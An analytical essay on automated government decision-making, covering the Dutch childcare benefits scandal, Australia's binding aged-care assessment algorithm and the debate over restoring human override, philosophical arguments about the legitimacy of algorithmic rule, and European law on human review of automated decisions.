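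The scandal came to light partly through parents who had used one childcare agency in Eindhoven. The authority had stopped their payments in 2014 because officials suspected the agency of fraud. In a 2017 report, the Dutch National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of more than 200 of these families. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws and two members of Parliament kept asking questions, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the following month.

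The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, and later fined it €2.75 million. The state has recognised tens of thousands of parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. Statistics Netherlands counted more than 1,000 children from affected families who had been placed in care, but when it later compared these families with similar ones, it found no sign that the scandal had made placement more likely.

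People chose the Eindhoven parents as targets and defended the all-or-nothing rule, so removing the algorithm would not have prevented the scandal. The rule made each wrong suspicion much more costly. For years, officials and judges could have questioned it without any software, but most did not.

### The Integrated Assessment Tool in aged care

Robodebt and the Dutch model were used to look for money that people should repay. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much help older people get to live at home. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *About aged care assessments* explains that earlier assessments were inconsistent and that the government wanted a single system after a Royal Commission on aged care recommended one. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) overview* (2023) reports that 22 assessment organisations tried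 the tool in 22,002 live assessments between April and July 2023. Assessors began using it nationally in July 2024.

An assessor interviews the older person and fills in 13 sections on topics such as health, social support and the home. The assessor can add standard tests, for example of memory or mobility. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels or finds her ineligible for ongoing support. The result depends on what she can do, how well her needs are already being met, and factors that make her care more complicated than that of similar people. The levels run from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* estimates that an error of one level can raise or lower a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000. A second algorithm decides how urgently she should receive the money.

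At first, assessors could accept or adjust the tool's result, according to official guidance from May 2025 cited in HelloCare (2025). From 1 November 2025, they had to accept the funding level for ongoing home support. Internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) show that they could still override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They could not move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department planned to monitor how often they used the override.

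Senator David Pocock asked officials at a hearing what the assessor was for if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that the assessor decides to run the algorithm and confirms that the answers describe the person accurately, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The assessor's written comments affect the plan for spending the money but not the funding level. If a woman cares for a disabled son and no question covers this, the assessor can mention it in the plan but cannot use it to raise her funding.

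The change also made it harder to say who is responsible for a bad result. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department blamed assessors when the tool produced inappropriate results. Independent MP Monique Ryan replied that the department had missed the point. An assessor who enters a wrong answer should be held responsible for it. But if every answer is correct and the result is still wrong, the assessor has no power to correct it, even though she is the only professional who has met the claimant. Arendt's phrase "rule by nobody" would describe this if the department then refused to accept responsibility for the formula.

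### The case for consistency

The government has a serious argument for removing the override. Greg Pugh, another official at the hearing, said that people with similar needs had received very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25 assessors approved the highest of the four older funding levels in 20% to 25% of cases nationally, but in up to 60% in some places. Pugh also took the A$4 billion that clients had not spent as evidence that some had received more than they needed.

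These figures suggest noise but do not measure it, because a district with many very frail people should approve more high-level packages than a healthier one. Measuring noise would require different assessors to assess the same people, as the insurance company did with its underwriters. The unspent money is even weaker evidence. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that Sam Rae, the minister responsible for aged care, later blamed a different underspend, of A$1.4 billion, mainly on providers' lack of capacity. A man who badly needs help showering will leave money unspent if nobody is available to help him.

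A fixed formula always gives the same level for the same answers, but assessors may still record different answers for the same person. One may record that a woman needs help to shower, and another that she manages with a rail. About 24% of assessments took place by phone, where the assessor could not watch the client try. An assessor who thinks the formula is too strict might also describe a client as frailer than she is, which would restore some discretion in a form that nobody could review.

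The tool also differs from the formulas that beat experts in Meehl's studies, which researchers checked against what later happened to people. Hindustan Times explains that designers of an assessment tool should ideally find out which levels of care lead to good results for people with different needs, but that there is no public evidence that anyone did so for this tool. Instead, experts estimated how much support people needed. The tool therefore resembles Dawes's model of the judges. It may be more consistent than the experts, but if they underestimated the needs of people with dementia, the tool will consistently underestimate them too.

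The same article warns that errors in the tool's 11 standard tests add up. They may, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so the number of tests alone does not show how accurate the result is.

The 2023 trial did not test the arrangement that took effect in 2025 either, since assessors in earlier trials could override the result. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data, mainly considering whether the data were good enough to build a formula that would work alongside human assessments. In its review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released with the other papers, Taylor Fry expressly left open whether the formula was good enough to replace the human decision-maker. It also said that a system meant to set funding should first run for a period without affecting anyone's money.

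In an internal list of likely questions, the department described the change as removing assessors' ability to use clinical judgment. It prepared the answer that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that officials would monitor it. A large sample helps to estimate the weights in a formula, but it does not correct a mistake in the formula's objective. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials later admitted they had not consulted anybody on the final version.

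Letting assessors override results again would not necessarily improve decisions. Some changes would correct mistakes, and others would bring back the old differences between districts. The department could investigate this with cases from before November 2025, when its guidance still allowed adjustments. It could ask independent clinicians to assess a random sample of people whose level an assessor had changed, without telling the clinicians the original or the changed level, and then check which was closer to the clinicians' own assessment.

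Appeals give only a rough idea of how often the tool is wrong, because people with reason to complain are more likely to ask for a review, and others may be too ill or confused to ask. The Medical Republic reports that by the time of the hearing the department had finished 181 of about 800 reviews and changed 24 decisions, or 13%. The Aged Care Guide gives a later count, in which reviewers changed 132 decisions, or 59% of those they ruled on, and upheld 92. People withdrew 215 other requests, and another 102 had no legal standing.

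### The Ombudsman's report and the Senate inquiry

On 26 October 2026, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson published a report on the system. *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his main finding, that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He objected that the law didn't let assessors replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and that the public couldn't tell how the tool turned answers into funding. The department had cited its trials and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 used to revise the formula. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

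Anderson also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the Robodebt commission. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. That would matter even if assessors could override the algorithm, since an unqualified assessor may not judge well when to do so.

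He called the tool a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was not one, and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be right, because a statistician could follow the formula's rules and ordinary regression equations, but the published rules left the equations out. The formula was opaque because of secrecy rather than complexity, so the department could make it less opaque by publishing more. The department released some information about the formula on 6 October 2026. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

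His investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint he reported, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. Such a case is a good reason to investigate, but it cannot show whether the tool makes more mistakes than assessors did. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". This concerns whether the department had given people grounds to trust the tool, and it can be correct even if the tool is accurate.

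Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important was to change the law to let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for referring complex cases upwards. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027.

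A Senate committee's interim report in November 2026 made 19 recommendations and called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms, according to Head Topics. HelloCare (2026) reported in June that the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill to restore the override. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the department made a smaller change, letting assessors edit an assessment afterwards but keeping the ban on overriding the result.

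Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that the committee found flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care. The tool can delay help for people it wrongly ranks as less urgent, but long queues existed before the override ended. *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, an outline by the national auditor (ANAO), reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025. Better scores would change who waits longest, but shortening the queue also requires more assessors, money and care workers.

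Ruston and others have compared the aged-care tool with Robodebt. The comparison is fair on oversight, because in both cases the government removed a human check and kept the system after warnings. But a court case established that Robodebt's method was unlawful, whereas the aged-care rules expressly prescribe how to reach each funding level. Anyone with the payslips could also prove a Robodebt debt false, while people can disagree in good faith about how much help a frail man needs. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* points to a broader similarity, which is that both systems promised to replace fallible judgment with something more consistent, efficient and fair. Robodebt did not apply the benefits law correctly, but the aged-care tool may still deliver the promised consistency.

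### Safety, fraud control or saving money

The desire to save money best explains Robodebt. The government counted on the savings in its budget before it had established that the debts were real. The Mandarin's *Finance tried to kill robodebt go-live* reports that senior ministers had doubted the financial assumptions from the start, which suggests that the argument inside the cabinet was also about money. A department mainly interested in accurate payments would have had good reason to reject income averaging, because it misses some real overpayments and produces false ones.

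The Dutch authorities were more concerned with fraud and the embarrassment it had caused them. Power's account of officials who protect themselves from blame fits the events of 2013 well. Ministers had to answer in Parliament for money that criminals had taken, but for several years hardly anybody in politics asked about parents who had wrongly lost their benefits. The government also had a financial motive, because it expected the extra checks to pay for themselves.

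The aged-care tool is the most closely connected with safety. The Royal Commission that recommended a single assessment system was investigating neglect and poor care, so concern about harm helped produce a common measure. The government decided later, while preparing the 2024–25 budget, to make the result binding. The department says funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out fairly. A desire to control spending would also explain the ban on changing a funding level, although Rae notes that the government has doubled the aged-care budget to A$44 billion. The two motives are hard to separate because a government can spend more in total and still want to know exactly how much each assessment will cost.

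The American programme WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a better test of the financial explanation. It began in six states in January 2026 and applies to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people. Technology companies use AI to help decide whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules before Medicare pays for them, and the companies receive a share of the spending they avert. The treatments include skin substitutes for wounds, on which Medicare's yearly spending rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs WISeR, says the programme also protects patients from unnecessary procedures.

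WISeR has a strong financial incentive to save money, but a qualified clinician must still approve every refusal of treatment. Australia made its aged-care results binding even though no assessor or software company earned a share of the savings. At least in these two programmes, a strong financial incentive is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a machine's output to be binding.

The clinician's approval does not remove the incentive, because she works for a company that earns more when Medicare pays less. If the company received 10% of averted spending, it would earn $2,000 by refusing a $20,000 implant but only $50 by refusing a $500 procedure. A company refusing treatments to make money would refuse expensive ones more often than cheap ones with an equally strong medical case. If it were instead acting out of concern for patients, its refusals would depend on how dangerous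 or ineffective the treatments were, not on their price. Medicare could test this by having independent doctors review a random sample of approvals and refusals without seeing the prices.

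## Whether rule by algorithm can be legitimate: the debate since 2013

Even if the independent review of Australia's aged-care tool found that the tool gives every older person the right level of funding, some philosophers would object to a law that forbids assessors to change the result. Their objection concerns legitimacy, which coercive public decisions must have for a government to exercise authority over people rightfully. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that the question of legitimacy comes before any question about fairness, because asking whether a system treats people equally assumes that it should have power over them.

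*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) defines legitimacy as the widespread belief that those in power exercise it rightfully, which a survey could measure. But people can believe in a government that deceives them or distrust one that treats them well, so philosophers mostly ask whether the belief would be correct. Some think the answer depends on a government's results, and others on its procedures. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), thinks it depends on both. He points out that someone who cared only about results could approve of cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, while someone who cared only about procedure could approve of a respectful process that clearly led to bad decisions.

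### Danaher's argument from opacity

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in and understand decisions. He took the word from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who contrasted organisations run through algorithms with markets, which are run through prices, and bureaucracies, which are run through laws. An algocracy can still employ officials. For example, a tax office would count as one if software chose whom to audit and inspectors carried out the audits.

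Danaher modelled his argument on one that the American philosopher David Estlund set out in order to reject. It concerns epistocracy, or rule by those who know best:

1. Some outcomes are better than others whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge public procedures by these outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach them.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have most or all of the authority.
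4. Legitimacy is therefore more likely when a knowledgeable few govern.

Estlund grants that some people know better than others but denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring such a right from knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy", a term Rost (2026) cites in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. A doctor may know which treatment a patient needs, but she has no right to force him to have it. Estlund also requires governments to justify their procedures with reasons that the people affected can understand and accept. Wise rulers may fail this test because they cannot put their reasons into words or make the public understand them.

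Danaher thinks software is even more likely to fail it. He argues:

1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher separates this worry from the more familiar one about organisations collecting personal data in secret. Laws on privacy and consent address secret collection, and in 2014 the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telephone companies store customers' data for up to two years. But a claimant could willingly hand over every fact about herself and still not know why a system refused her. Danaher considers this opacity at least as serious as secret collection, because it affects whether the state may exercise authority over her at all.

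Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. People used to arrange warehouses by type, with books in one place and furniture in another. To save space and time, Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is room. The workers know this purpose, but they can only find things by following a route that the software plots. Danaher fears that governments will drift into the same position, starting with systems that people can understand and gradually adding others that they cannot.

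He thinks that if the state is to respect a taxpayer as an equal, she must be able to examine and challenge the factors that make a system pick her out as a likely tax evader. Telling her only that the system picks out likely evaders is not enough, though he does not expect citizens to read computer code. He says this is difficult to arrange because companies and governments have an interest in keeping their systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and a public decision often depends on many programs that interact. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) likewise distinguishes opacity that comes from complexity from opacity that owners create by withholding information.

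Reliance on algorithms limits understanding more for some tasks than for others. For predictions about people's lives, a simple formula can be about as accurate as a complicated one, as with the two-factor rival to COMPAS and the four-variable model of family outcomes. An agency making such predictions can therefore often avoid the opacity that comes from complexity by using a formula short enough to print in a letter to each claimant.

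Human decisions can also be opaque. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and Siegfried Sporer reviewed research on judges in 2010 and found that the reasons judges gave for their sentences did not reliably show what had influenced them. In one study, judges deciding on bail mentioned defendants' ties to the community but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation. A defendant who reads such a judge's reasons may wrongly believe he understands the decision, but he can still appeal against those reasons, whereas an unexplained score gives him none to appeal against.

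It is also unclear how strong Danaher means his conclusion to be. His premise that legitimate procedures "must" allow participation and comprehension sounds absolute. But he accepts that good results can make up for some loss of both, and he describes opacity as one consideration against a system, to be weighed with others. On that reading, a government needs a strong justification for using an opaque system, but the system may still be legitimate.

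### Why he rejects both resistance and adaptation

In 2013 the writer Evgeny Morozov urged people to resist such systems by sabotaging them. Danaher doubts that this would work, because the devices that collect data are everywhere and people depend on them. He also thinks sabotage could be wrong, because tax offices are short of staff and software that spots suspicious patterns helps them collect revenue for public services. Tal Zarsky, a legal scholar, adds that automated profiling could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and suggests that privileged people may prefer human profilers because they expect to benefit from that bias. Danaher is more cautious about this benefit, since programmers can build the same bias into the software, but he concludes that dismantling the systems would sacrifice too much.

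He then considers four ways to keep the systems and help people to understand them.

| Proposal | Danaher's objection |
|---|---|
| Require people to review the algorithms | Some algorithms defeat even experts. Where experts can follow them, everyone else has to trust the experts. |
| Improve people's minds with drugs or implants | Modest improvements would not let anyone follow systems that handle billions of items of data. |
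| Let citizens record and monitor the authorities | A recording can show what an official did, but not how an algorithm reached its result. |
| Give everyone an algorithmic assistant | People would depend on whoever built the assistant, and might simply defer to it. |

He had himself proposed improving people's minds in a 2013 article. In discussing the assistants, he cites contests in which people and chess programs played as teams. Top players could be poor partners because they second-guessed the program too often. If a claimant's assistant also works best when she does not question it, she has a second system to obey. He also considers merging human minds with the algorithms, but calls this speculative and doubts that the individual citizen whom liberal politics is meant to respect would survive it.

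Danaher thinks a combination might work. The law could allow only systems that experts can understand, and enhancement could bring ordinary citizens up to the experts' level. He is pessimistic, though, because the technology for this may not arrive in time.

His objection to review sets a very high standard. People already rely on lawyers to explain statutes and on doctors to explain diagnoses. He accepts this reliance but calls it a compromise that we should escape if we can, and he fears that data-mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else. But some versions of that compromise are better for claimants than others. If Australia published its aged-care equations, a charity could hire a statistician to check a client's result and a rival could check that statistician's work, so the client could at least choose which expert to trust.

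### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher oversimplifies. In his view, opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of the duties rulers owe them. Suppose a city times its traffic lights with a model nobody can follow. A driver cannot tell why she waits 40 seconds instead of 30, but it is hard to name a right the city has violated. If an equally opaque model stops her disability payment, she cannot contest the decision because she does not know what to dispute.

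This explains well why people object to some opaque systems and tolerate others. Volkov then argues, more surprisingly, that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these duties in the relevant sense, so the standards philosophers use to judge human rulers apply to them with less force. Anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate would therefore need new grounds.

The step is more plausible for an imagined state that an algorithm governs alone than for a welfare office. A tax office that uses a calculator still owes people an explanation, even though the calculator does not. Similarly, a welfare department that adopts a scoring system keeps its duties to claimants, and if the system prevents it from fulfilling them, the department has done wrong. In the imagined state, nobody owes citizens an answer, and that could itself be the ground Volkov is looking for, as it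 would be for Arendt.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* gives opacity a more direct role by making publicity part of legitimacy. Reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those in power exercise it legitimately and with proper authority. A secret formula would fail this requirement even if it never made a mistake. The traffic lights might pass, provided citizens could find out who authorised the model and what it was for. On this view, people mainly need to understand the city's right to use the model, which is more achievable than understanding the model itself.

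### Existing law and the auditing of algorithms

In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that agencies' responsible use of machine learning fits within existing administrative law and needs no new theory of legitimacy. American courts require Congress to provide an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power to an agency. Coglianese and Lehr think automation can meet this requirement because an algorithm cannot run until somebody has specified what it should maximise or minimise.

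They apply the courts' usual test of fair procedure in the same way. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about a man whose disability benefits had stopped without a prior hearing, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to make mistakes and how far extra safeguards would help, and what those safeguards would cost the government. Under this test, accuracy counts in an algorithm's favour. In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), they add that the law mostly requires agencies to give adequate reasons, not to reveal everything. An agency could explain what its algorithm is designed to achieve and how well it performed in tests, without publishing the code.

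This is a strong reply, at least in the United States, to anyone who says that automated government is lawless. It is a weaker reply to Danaher, since a procedure can be lawful and still fail to give people what he thinks they are owed. General reasons also may not help a claimant challenge her own result. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that two common remedies, publishing how a system works and telling people what would have changed the outcome, promise to empower people but leave them dependent on others. A letter might tell a man that he would have qualified with an income 2,000 lower. He would then know what to change, but not whether the cut-off is justified. Pamuk wants explanations that help the public scrutinise the government's power.

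In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein answer the complaint that algorithms are opaque by arguing that the human mind is harder to inspect. An official who discriminates may lie about it or be unaware of it, whereas an investigator can examine an algorithm's data and objective and rerun it with different inputs.

An auditor can have a model score the same 1,000 benefit applications twice, once with each applicant listed as Dutch and once as foreign. If the model flags 50 applications in the first run and 130 in the second, nationality alone accounts for the 80 extra flags. This test is unreliable with a human official, who might recognise a file she had already seen. Researchers can send matched files to different officials, but that measures the officials' average behaviour and can't show what happened in one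 office on one day.

The auditor's test would miss discrimination that does not depend on the nationality field. If the model also uses postcodes, and foreign nationals live in particular districts, it can still disadvantage them. The auditor also needs access, which Kleinberg and his co-authors accept, and they want the law to make organisations keep the records that an audit requires. The families in the Dutch childcare scandal could not have run the test while the tax authority did not disclose its model. Even a perfect audit shows only how a model treats thousands of cases overall, and a claimant usually wants to know about their own.

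### Government by profile

Audits and explanations help people who know that a system has made a decision about them. The Belgian philosophers Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns described a kind of government that people may never notice, in an article of 2013 on what they call algorithmic governmentality. They borrowed the second word from Michel Foucault, who used it for the ways in which authorities guide people's conduct. The process they describe has three stages:

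1. Organisations collect large amounts of data, often as a by-product of other activities and with no particular question in mind.
2. Software finds correlations in the data and builds profiles of behaviour from them.
3. Organisations use the profiles to anticipate what people will do, and change their surroundings accordingly.

Rouvroy and Berns argue that rule by algorithm bypasses people's reasons. A driver can understand a speed limit and choose to obey it, or break it and tell a court that she was taking her son to hospital. If her car cannot go faster than the limit, she has no rule to disobey and nobody to persuade. Profiling is similar, because it combines fragments of her data with patterns from millions of other people, and nobody asks her what she intends or why. It also looks neutral, because the patterns seem to come from the data and not from anybody's opinion.

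An authority that waits for an offence can ask the offender to explain himself, but one that acts on a forecast of risk intervenes before he has done anything to explain. The pursuit of safety therefore gives it a reason to act when people have least to say. *Erasing Agonism* (2026) makes the related argument that algorithmic government goes even further in suppressing dispute than the almost unlimited sovereign defended in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*.

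The argument fits some systems much better than others. Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than a profile, and people were asked to explain themselves, though many could not find the payslips. The Dutch risk model is a better example because it treated families as suspects based on features they shared with others. But people chose what that model should look for, so the neutrality that Rouvroy and Berns describe is an appearance that a determined journalist or legislator can dispel. Actuaries were also treating people as members of a class long before data mining, and a driver who pays more for insurance because he is 19 has no better chance to give his reasons than someone profiled by an algorithm.

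### Scherz on anxiety and prudence

Rouvroy and Berns say more about what authorities do with forecasts than about why people put up with it. The Catholic theologian Paul Scherz offers an answer in *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022). According to Law & Liberty's *Analyzing Anxiety*, he begins with Pascal's mathematics of gambling in the seventeenth century, which gradually taught people to see every choice as a bet. They came to picture the future as a tree of possible paths, and then to think that a responsible person has to calculate which is best. His argument continues roughly as follows:

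1. People who see life this way feel responsible for every path they did not take, and become anxious.
2. They look for security, and willingly give up much of their freedom to managers who promise to reduce the risks.
3. Managers can keep that promise only if people behave predictably, so they treat people as objects to predict and steer.
4. Total security is impossible, so the anxiety remains.

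Scherz's alternative is prudence, which he takes from Thomas Aquinas. A prudent person first asks what she is trying to achieve and then uses risk estimates to help her think about it with others. A daughter deciding whether her father can go on living alone might look up the chance that a man of his age will have a serious fall. She would also ask him what he wants from his remaining years, which she cannot learn from a fall rate. Law & Liberty reports that Scherz also thinks relying too much on calculation is undemocratic, because most people cannot follow the models.

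Several of his premises are theological. According to Reading Religion, he thinks modern people carry more responsibility than they need to because they have rejected God's providence, and that those who seek total security end up serving Mammon, "the god of security and profit". He also holds that people bear the image of God and that their choices should aim at transcendent goods. A reader who rejects these premises has no reason to think that providence will take care of what calculation leaves out. But an atheist can accept other premises, such as that models do badly with unprecedented events, or that governments should address people as beings who can reason.

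The premise about anxiety is a psychological claim that would need evidence. Researchers could test whether people who worry more about possible futures are more willing to accept automated control, and whether accepting it calms them. The premise also leaves out many of the people in the welfare cases. The authority imposed the checks on the Dutch parents, who did not trade their freedom for security. Scherz could reply that anxious voters demanded strict control of fraud, but then one group lost its freedom because of another group's fear.

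One reviewer of the book doubts that predictive models control people in the way Scherz assumes, since they might only inform a doctor or lawyer who then makes the decision. Scherz cites a case in which an official tragically refused to override an algorithm's advice, and the reviewer asks whether this is the norm or a terrible exception. Boston's food inspectors passed over most of the computer's choices, which supports the reviewer's doubt, but Australia's aged-care tool is binding, which supports Scherz. Another reservation, raised in Law & Liberty, is that prudence is more useful to an anxious individual than as a plan for a whole society. A ministry sharing a budget among hundreds of thousands of people cannot have the daughter's conversation with each of them.

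### Nguyen on value capture

Even if a ministry measures what it wants, it may gradually come to want something else. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, and his 2024 article "Value Capture" describes how it happens to both people and institutions. Someone whose values are rich and subtle, or still developing, enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number. The simplified version then comes to dominate her reasoning about what to do. In one of his examples, a person buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up pursuing the step count even when this doesn't improve her health.

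Numbers have this power partly because people can understand them outside the setting that produced them, as Porter also argued. Everyone can understand a step count, whereas a person's own idea of health may depend on her bad knee and her love of swimming. Nguyen objects that a person who adopts such a measure lets an outside institution decide what matters to her, in terms it chose because they were easy to count and compare.

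A care home manager might want her 40 residents to be safe and also to keep their independence. She could encourage them to walk in the garden every day, or keep them in their chairs most of the time.

| | Daily walks | Mostly seated |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in a year | 12 | 6 |
| Residents who can still walk alone after a year | 30 | 18 |

The manager at first thinks that keeping one resident on his feet is worth about as much as preventing one fall. By that rough measure, daily walks score 18 (30 − 12) and the seated plan scores 12 (18 − 6), so the walks are better. The regulator then begins to publish each home's number of falls. The seated plan leads to half as many falls as the walks, and the manager, now counting only falls, adopts it.

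She might do so because she fears a bad rating, even though she still believes in the walks. In that case she is gaming the measure, and her values have not changed. Or she might have come to think that good care simply means few falls, in which case her values have been captured by the measure. An outsider could tell the difference by ending publication. A manager who was gaming the measure would bring back the walks, but a captured one would keep the residents in their chairs and believe she was looking after them well.

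Value capture resembles Winner's "reverse adaptation", in which organisations adjust their goals to fit their tools. Nguyen also describes what happens to the person, and explains that it can feel like progress because a clear target is a relief to someone with many conflicting aims. He does not show how common the process is. Measures can also enrich people's values, as when staff at a care home count falls for the first time and discover that most happen at night in a badly lit corridor. Even people who reason from their own values need some facts, since a manager who refused to count anything could neglect her residents without knowing it.

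A government might judge whether an automated system is legitimate by asking whether the public approves of it. If years of published ratings have taught the families of care home residents that a good home is one with few falls, they will approve of a formula that minimises falls. Their approval is sincere, but because the ratings helped to produce it, it is weaker evidence that the formula serves what they would otherwise have wanted.

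### If the system is accurate and explainable

It is hard to verify that a system is fully accurate, because nobody can see what people would have done if an authority had not acted on its prediction. Jotwell describes this difficulty, which also applies to the jailed defendants in the New York bail study. A prediction can also cause the behavior it predicts. For example, an office might stop a man's benefit because it expects him to cheat, and he might then take undeclared work to feed his children.

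If Australia could show that its aged-care formula was right about everybody, and sent each person a letter clearly explaining her result, the objections from opacity would lose most of their force. Claimants could examine the factors, as Danaher wants, and use the explanation to exercise the rights that concern Volkov. The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority would also give the formula some support. As Rost explains, Raz thinks an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. They need not understand how it reaches its decisions, provided they can judge its record, and this formula's record would be excellent.

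Danaher's premise about participation would still hold, since people can fully understand a decision they had no part in. So would Estlund's objection that being right does not entitle anyone to rule. Rost also cites the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has an unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person always uses it kindly. Citizens would be unfree in this sense under a flawless formula that they could neither contest nor repeal.

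Institutions can meet these objections without giving up the formula. Parliament could debate its aims, and an independent tribunal could hear complaints and order changes. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) reserves "algocracy" for systems that support genuinely human institutions and uses "algoarchy" for those that have eliminated the places where people can resist. It warns that isolated workers who click "approve" all day provide only formal control. On this view, legitimacy depends less on accuracy than on whether somebody has the power to reject the system's decisions.

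Rouvroy and Berns's complaint is still partly valid, because a person who receives an explanation only after the decision has had no chance to give her own reasons. A hearing beforehand would answer the complaint for decisions about individuals, if what she said could change the result. It would do little about the quiet adjustments to people's surroundings that most concerned Rouvroy and Berns, such as default settings, because nobody holds hearings about them.

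Nguyen's objection is the hardest to answer with better technology. Accuracy is always relative to a target, so a perfect forecast of falls would only help the captured manager keep more residents in their chairs. Explanations may add to the problem. In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021), Nguyen argues that experts who must justify themselves to the public are tempted to act only on reasons outsiders can follow. A nurse who senses that a resident is losing heart may find that hard to defend in a report, and a formula that must be explainable may omit it for the same reason. The remedy is to revise the target regularly with people who know the residents, however well a system hits the existing one.

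Scherz's theological objections also remain for those who share his faith, as does Weizenbaum's claim that some human matters should not be left to a computer, however well it performs. Most of the other remaining objections would apply equally to a clerk who followed the same binding formula by hand.

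## Human review of automated decisions: what the law requires and what reviewers do, 2018 to 2026

Legislators have usually answered such objections by requiring that a person be able to check and change a system's output. This preserves human judgment only if reviewers have the power, time and information to override the output, and do so mainly when it is wrong. Several laws now assume that reviewers meet these conditions, and researchers have been testing parts of that assumption since the 1990s.

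### European law

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the restriction on fully automated decisions to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying on automated processing alone to assess people's behaviour. The best-known successor to that law is Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a benefit or an online loan. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

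European regulators' 2017 guidance says that a token review does not count as human involvement, so an organisation cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having somebody approve every output.

Another way to avoid Article 22 was to split the decision between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to banks. When a bank refused a woman credit and she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, SCHUFA could say that the bank had made the decision, but the bank did not know how the score had been calculated. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether Article 22 applies to a score can therefore depend on how people use it, which a contract or policy document may not show. In 2025 the court added that organisations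 must explain the procedure they actually applied. An organisation that wants to withhold details as a trade secret must put that claim to a regulator or court.

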